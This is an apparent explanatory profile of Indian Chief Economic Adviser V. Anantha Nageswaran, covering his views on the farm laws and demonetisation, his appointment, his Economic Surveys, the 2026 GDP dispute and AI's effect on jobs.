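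In one of his last columns, in December 2021, Nageswaran drew on the dispute over India's farm laws to argue that reformers must plan for the people who lose from their reforms. In 2020 the government had passed three laws that let private traders buy crops outside the state-regulated markets, made contract farming easier and relaxed limits on storing food. Farmers, mostly from Punjab and Haryana, camped outside Delhi for a year, and in November 2021 the prime minister gave in and repealed the laws.

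A trader who bought 100 rupees' worth of wheat in a Punjab market paid about 8.5 rupees in fees and commission, which the new law allowed him to avoid by buying elsewhere. The state government and the commission agents would have lost that income. Farmers feared that the markets would then decline, and that the government's purchases at guaranteed prices would decline too. Farmers across the country would have gained, but they could not be sure of this and had little reason to march.

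Compensation might have softened the opposition, but the dispute was only partly about money. The central government had first issued the laws as emergency orders and then hurried them through Parliament, although farming is largely a matter for the states. In *Can India Grow?*, Nageswaran had wanted state governments to lead agricultural reform.

Nageswaran defended demonetisation, the cancellation of high-value notes in 2016, in an Indian Express article of November 2020, which Inmathi quotes. He credited it with bringing businesses into the formal economy and speeding up digital payments. He also said it had started a debate about informal work and led to a new classification of small firms and milder penalties under company law. When the article appeared, he was a part-time adviser to the prime minister who had ordered demonetisation.

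The claim about digital payments has good support. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Gita Gopinath and two colleagues found that people took up electronic payments faster in Indian districts where new notes were scarcer. But they also found that the shortage cut output and employment by about 2 percent in the last quarter of 2016, an effect that faded over the following months. FEPS's *A Changing India* says that informal workers, who deal in cash, suffered most.

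Demonetisation was originally meant to catch people with hoards of untaxed money, who would not dare to take it to a bank. The Reserve Bank reported in 2018 that over 99 percent of the cancelled notes had come back. By late 2020 the public held roughly 50 percent more cash than before demonetisation, partly because of the pandemic. The GST arrived in July 2017, and its effect on formal business is hard to separate from that of demonetisation. The changes to company law and to the classification of small firms came years later, and the government could have made them without demonetisation.

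## How did he enter government, and what has he done there?

Nageswaran's first government post was a part-time seat on the prime minister's advisory council. He was not on the council when the government renewed it in late September 2019. The government kept the chairman, Bibek Debroy, but left out Rathin Roy and Shamika Ravi, whom The Hindu (2019) called the two dissenting members.

Three weeks later, on 16 October, the government added Nageswaran to the council, along with Neelkanth Mishra of Credit Suisse and Nilesh Shah of Kotak Mahindra Asset Management, who both worked in the financial markets. According to Free Press Journal's *New entrants to PM economic advisory council* (2019), the aim was to halt a slowdown. Growth had dropped to 5 percent in April-June, the lowest in 25 quarters. The IMF and the Reserve Bank had just cut their forecasts for the year to about 6 percent, and actual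 growth turned out to be about 4 percent.

Almost nothing is known about his work on the council. Roychoudhury (2019), in *Govt expands PM's Economic Advisory Council; appoints 3 part-time members*, reported that the council had sent the prime minister's office three or four papers in its previous term, all unpublished. Its task force on employment had already sent a brief on how to counter the slowdown and create jobs. Nageswaran had published a policy paper on jobs with Natarajan the month before, so he was an obvious person for the task force to consult, but there seems to be no public record that it did.

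The government next renewed the council on 27 October 2021 and left him out. According to EAC-PM (2021), Mishra and Shah stayed, and Rakesh Mohan, Poonam Gupta and T. T. Ram Mohan joined.

### The appointment

The finance ministry advertised the CEA's post that same month, and Krishnamurthy Subramanian left it on 17 December. ThePrint's *Who is V Anantha Nageswaran, new chief economic advisor?* reported that the shortlist consisted of Nageswaran, Gupta, Sanjeev Sanyal from inside the ministry, and Pami Dua, a former member of the committee that sets India's interest rates. A senior official told ThePrint that Nageswaran "was always seen as an underdog".

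Gupta joined the council in the renewal that left him out, and she was also on the shortlist for Chief Economic Adviser. This counts against the idea that the government took him off the council because it already had him in mind for that job. The government doesn't seem to have explained either decision.

He took charge on Friday, 28 January 2022, too late to contribute to the Survey due that Monday, which Sanyal's team had written. According to a senior official cited in *Govt appoints V Anantha Nageswaran as new Chief Economic Advisor* (Roychoudhury, 2022), the ministry had not decided whether the new CEA would attend the press briefing on it. The first Survey prepared under him was the next one, for 2022-23.

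The reported reactions were friendly. Rathin Roy, whom the government had dropped from the council in 2019, also criticized the ministry when he tweeted that Nageswaran would "bring much-needed expertise back to the finance ministry". One person who knew him told Roychoudhury that he was open to opposing views and worked hard to understand "the nuts and bolts of an issue". Others thought his biggest task would be producing ideas the government could act on.

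People tend to be generous in the week of an appointment, so a forecast he had just published is a better test of his judgment. He had written that growth could average 9 percent over 2021-22 and 2022-23, and that oil prices made inflation a worry. Russia invaded Ukraine four weeks after he took office. Growth averaged between 8 and 9 percent in the official figures, and inflation in 2022-23 was 6.7 percent, above the Reserve Bank's upper limit of 6, so he was about right on both.

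### Four Surveys

Nageswaran has overseen four Surveys. The Survey for 2023-24 came out in July 2024, after a general election, and the next followed six months later.

Deregulation was the main theme of the Survey for 2024-25. The Government of India's preface argued that "lowering the cost of business through deregulation" would speed up growth and employment when the world economy was giving growth little support. Rules burden small firms most because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If inspections, fees and paperwork cost every firm 300,000 rupees a year, they would take 3 percent of sales at a workshop that sells 10 million rupees of goods a year, and 0.03 percent at a factory that sells a billion.

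The next day, in the budget speech, the finance minister announced a high-level committee to review licences, permissions and other rules outside the financial sector. The Survey and the speech probably came out of the same discussions inside the government, since one day was too short for her to have taken the idea from the published Survey. Nageswaran presumably took part in those discussions. T. V. Somanathan, his co-author on the derivatives book, was by then cabinet secretary, India's most senior civil servant. State governments control many of the rules that trouble small firms, such as those on land, buildings and factory inspections, and the finance ministry can only try to persuade them to make changes.

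The preface to the Government of India's *Economic Survey 2025-26* (2026) took up a related idea, the "entrepreneurial state". According to Vajiram & Ravi's *Economic Survey 2025–26 Preface*, a summary for civil service candidates, this means a state that can handle uncertainty while India tries to become a developed country. Such a state needs officials who will try things that may fail, but Nageswaran and Natarajan had earlier blamed Indian officials' caution on their fear of prosecution.

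Nageswaran thinks private companies have not done their share. The government cut corporate tax in 2019 to encourage investment. In the preface to the 2023-24 Survey, he pointed out that the pre-tax profits of a sample of more than 33,000 companies had nearly quadrupled between 2019-20 and 2022-23, while hiring and pay had hardly kept up. He made the same point in September 2026, telling a business audience that the private sector "must invest, must hire and compensate fairly", according to Business Today's *Private sector must invest, must hire and compensate fairly* (2026). He also said that policy could not be the only thing driving the economy.

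Companies would probably all gain if they all paid more, because workers are also customers. But a company that raises wages alone bears the whole cost and gets back very little of the extra spending. Firms also tend to build factories when they expect to sell more, whatever an adviser tells them. Appeals of this kind therefore probably have little effect.

A third theme was inflation, which is the Reserve Bank's responsibility. The 2023-24 Survey suggested that India should consider an inflation target that leaves out food, because food prices usually jump after a bad harvest and higher interest rates don't increase the supply. Shaktikanta Das, then governor of the Reserve Bank, replied within weeks that the bank could not ignore food, which made up nearly half of the price index. The target still includes food.

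Nageswaran returned to the subject on 13 November 2026, a month after the Reserve Bank had raised its main rate to 5.5 percent, the first increase in nearly four years. He said that raising rates "will not solve the supply-induced problems" and might make things worse, according to The New Indian Express' *Interest rate changes may fail to tackle supply-driven inflation, warns CEA* (2026). He was speaking about countries in general and expected supply shocks to dominate the world for 25 to 30 years. Central bankers usually answer that they raise rates to stop a jump in food or oil prices from spreading to wages and other prices. That answer is weaker if the shocks keep coming, because each one would require another round of high rates.

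In February 2025, three weeks after the deregulation Survey, the government extended his contract by two years, to 31 March 2027. If he serves the full term, he will have been CEA for just over five years, longer than any of his four predecessors, and will have overseen a fifth Survey. As of early December 2026, the government does not seem to have announced a successor or a further extension.

### The dispute over GDP

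India's official growth figures looked excellent in June 2026. The statistics ministry, which is separate from the finance ministry, estimated that gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, grew 7.7 percent in 2025-26, adjusted for inflation. The estimate came from a new series, introduced in February, that moved the base year from 2011-12 to 2022-23.

Raghuram Rajan, a former CEA, was sceptical of India's high GDP growth. "Something is off," he told India Today TV, according to Free Press Journal's *Raghuram Rajan Questions Whether India’s High GDP Growth Reflects Ground Reality*. He would expect companies to invest more if the economy were growing so fast. He also said that foreign direct investment was well down and that foreign fund managers had been selling.

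Nageswaran replied within days, in an interview with the news agency ANI that Asia Bulletin carried. He said that critics believed weak figures but doubted strong ones, and recalled that nobody called the fall in GDP exaggerated when it dropped by about 25 percent in April-June 2020. He also pointed out that the new series had lowered the estimate of GDP from 357 trillion rupees to 345 trillion, whereas other countries' revisions often raise theirs. He thought sceptics were wrong to extend past trends in a straight line because India's economy is too complex for that.

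His point about 2020 is weaker than it sounds. Many economists did dispute that figure, but they thought the true fall was larger, because statisticians had little direct data on small informal businesses. Poor measurement of the informal sector is still one of the critics' main complaints, so they have been fairly consistent.

The smaller total doesn't settle the matter either, because growth depends on two years. If GDP rises from 100 to 106, growth is 6 percent. If a revision then lowers those figures to 96 and 103, growth becomes 7.3 percent. Something similar happened at the previous change of base year, in 2015, which Nageswaran also cited in the ministry's defence. The ministry cut its estimate of GDP for 2011-12 by about 2 percent and raised its estimate of growth for 2013-14 from about 5 percent to 6.9 percent.

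Rajan was asking why two sets of current figures disagreed, not making a straight-line forecast. Nageswaran had given a more direct answer at an NDTV event the day before the interview, where he said that listed companies had begun to invest more, according to IANS's *India better placed to withstand global shocks as external risks ease* (2026). Rajan's evidence is indirect, since an economy can grow for years on public works and on services that need few factories, and foreigners sell Indian shares for many reasons.

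The argument grew sharper at the end of August, when the ministry reported growth of 7.8 percent for April-June 2026, during an energy crisis. Subhash Chandra Garg, a former finance secretary, said that growth at current prices would have been only about 2.6 percent if the ministry had not cut the previous year's figure from 86 trillion rupees to 80 trillion. The ministry replied that the higher figure belonged to the old series, according to The Pioneer's *Govt says 7.8% growth is solid, not a statistical trick* (2026).

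The ministry was right about this. Garg's 2.6 percent implies GDP of about 88.3 trillion rupees for the quarter. That is growth of 10.4 percent, before adjusting for inflation, from the new series' figure of 80.0 trillion a year earlier. The first estimate in the new series for that earlier quarter was 80.3 trillion, which would have given growth of 9.9 percent, so revisions within the new series added about half a percentage point.

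The opposition Congress party's objection was about prices. Its spokesman Jairam Ramesh pointed out that the GDP figures implied inflation of only 2.3 percent, while wholesale prices had risen by more than 9 percent, according to Chougule (2026), in *Trust Deficit*. Such a gap can arise honestly. GDP counts value added, meaning a firm's sales minus the inputs it buys. Take an invented factory that makes the same goods from the same inputs in both years, while its selling price rises by 5 percent and its input prices by 20 percent:

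| | Last year | This year | This year at last year's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 105 | 100 |
| Inputs | 60 | 72 | 60 |
| Value added | 40 | 33 | 40 |

The factory produced as much as before, so its real value added is still 40. Statisticians get this answer by adjusting sales and inputs separately for price changes, a method called double deflation. India's old method used a single price index. Dividing the current value added of 33 by an index of 1.05 gives 31.4, a false fall of 21 percent. In this example, the price of value added falls by over 17 percent although every price the factory pays or charges has gone up. Low inflation in the GDP figures therefore doesn't prove manipulation when energy costs are soaring.

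But it matters a great deal whether the ministry applies double deflation everywhere, as the economist Rajeswari Sengupta explained in Business Standard's *The GDP debate, redux* (2026). When steel prices rise, steelmakers' margins grow and those of steel users shrink. If statisticians correct the users' figures but not the steelmakers', they overstate output. The ministry had not said how widely it used the method. Its index of input prices was still being tested, and its new price index for services covered only seven sub-sectors.

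Sengupta also found that the volume of imports fell by 1 percent in the quarter, yet manufacturing and the rest of the secondary sector, which depend on imports, grew by about 10 percent. No choice of method easily explains this difference. She asked the ministry to publish a full account of its sources and methods. Arvind Subramanian, another former CEA, similarly said in Business Today's *GDP growth at 7.8%* (2026) that the figures were technically plausible but the government had to do more to restore trust.

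Nageswaran had a stronger case for the statisticians' honesty than for the reliability of their statistics, because outsiders can't check the figures without the details that Sengupta wanted. He had also said in June that nobody accused the ministry of political bias, but by September the Congress party was calling the figures "statistical gymnastics".

### Artificial intelligence

In mid-2022 Nageswaran wrote that AI could not fully replace reading and writing, because it could not easily copy the ability to connect ideas. He admitted that this might be "a hope masquerading as a forecast".

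The Surveys have become more detailed on AI. The 2024-25 Survey had a chapter on it, Government of India's *Labour in the AI Era*, which argued that obstacles to wide use of AI, such as unreliability and poor infrastructure, "create a window for policymakers". It also warned, citing an IMF paper, that governments might have to tax the extra profits of companies that replaced workers with AI, as ThePrint reported. The 2025-26 Survey favoured "sequencing regulation alongside deployment", according to Outlook Business' *Late Entry An Edge, India Can Chase Inclusive, Resource-Efficient AI Path*.

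The Government of India's 2025-26 chapter presented foreign research on jobs as somewhat reassuring, but warned against complacency. It cited Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues as finding only a minor difference in job prospects between occupations more and less exposed to AI. It omitted their best-known result, a relative fall of more than 10 percent in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations.

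Nageswaran has moved towards that result in his own remarks. In June 2026 he said there was "far too much fear and far too little information" about AI, according to webindia123's *AI can be more disruptive* (2026). He accepted, though, that some entry-level work was at risk. He advised workers to learn skills that complement AI and recommended trades such as plumbing and welding, according to Free Press Journal's *CEA Nageswaran Calls For Shift From White-Collar Jobs To Trade Skills*.

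On 18 September, three days after he appealed to companies to hire, he told management teachers that "the bottom rungs of the ladder are being sawn off". He said young people had always learned judgement by doing routine work, which AI now did. According to Prokerala's *AI could pose major challenge to management education by replacing entry-level work* (2026), he proposed teaching judgement directly, through case studies and decision-making exercises, so that managers would know what to ask an AI system and when to trust its answers.
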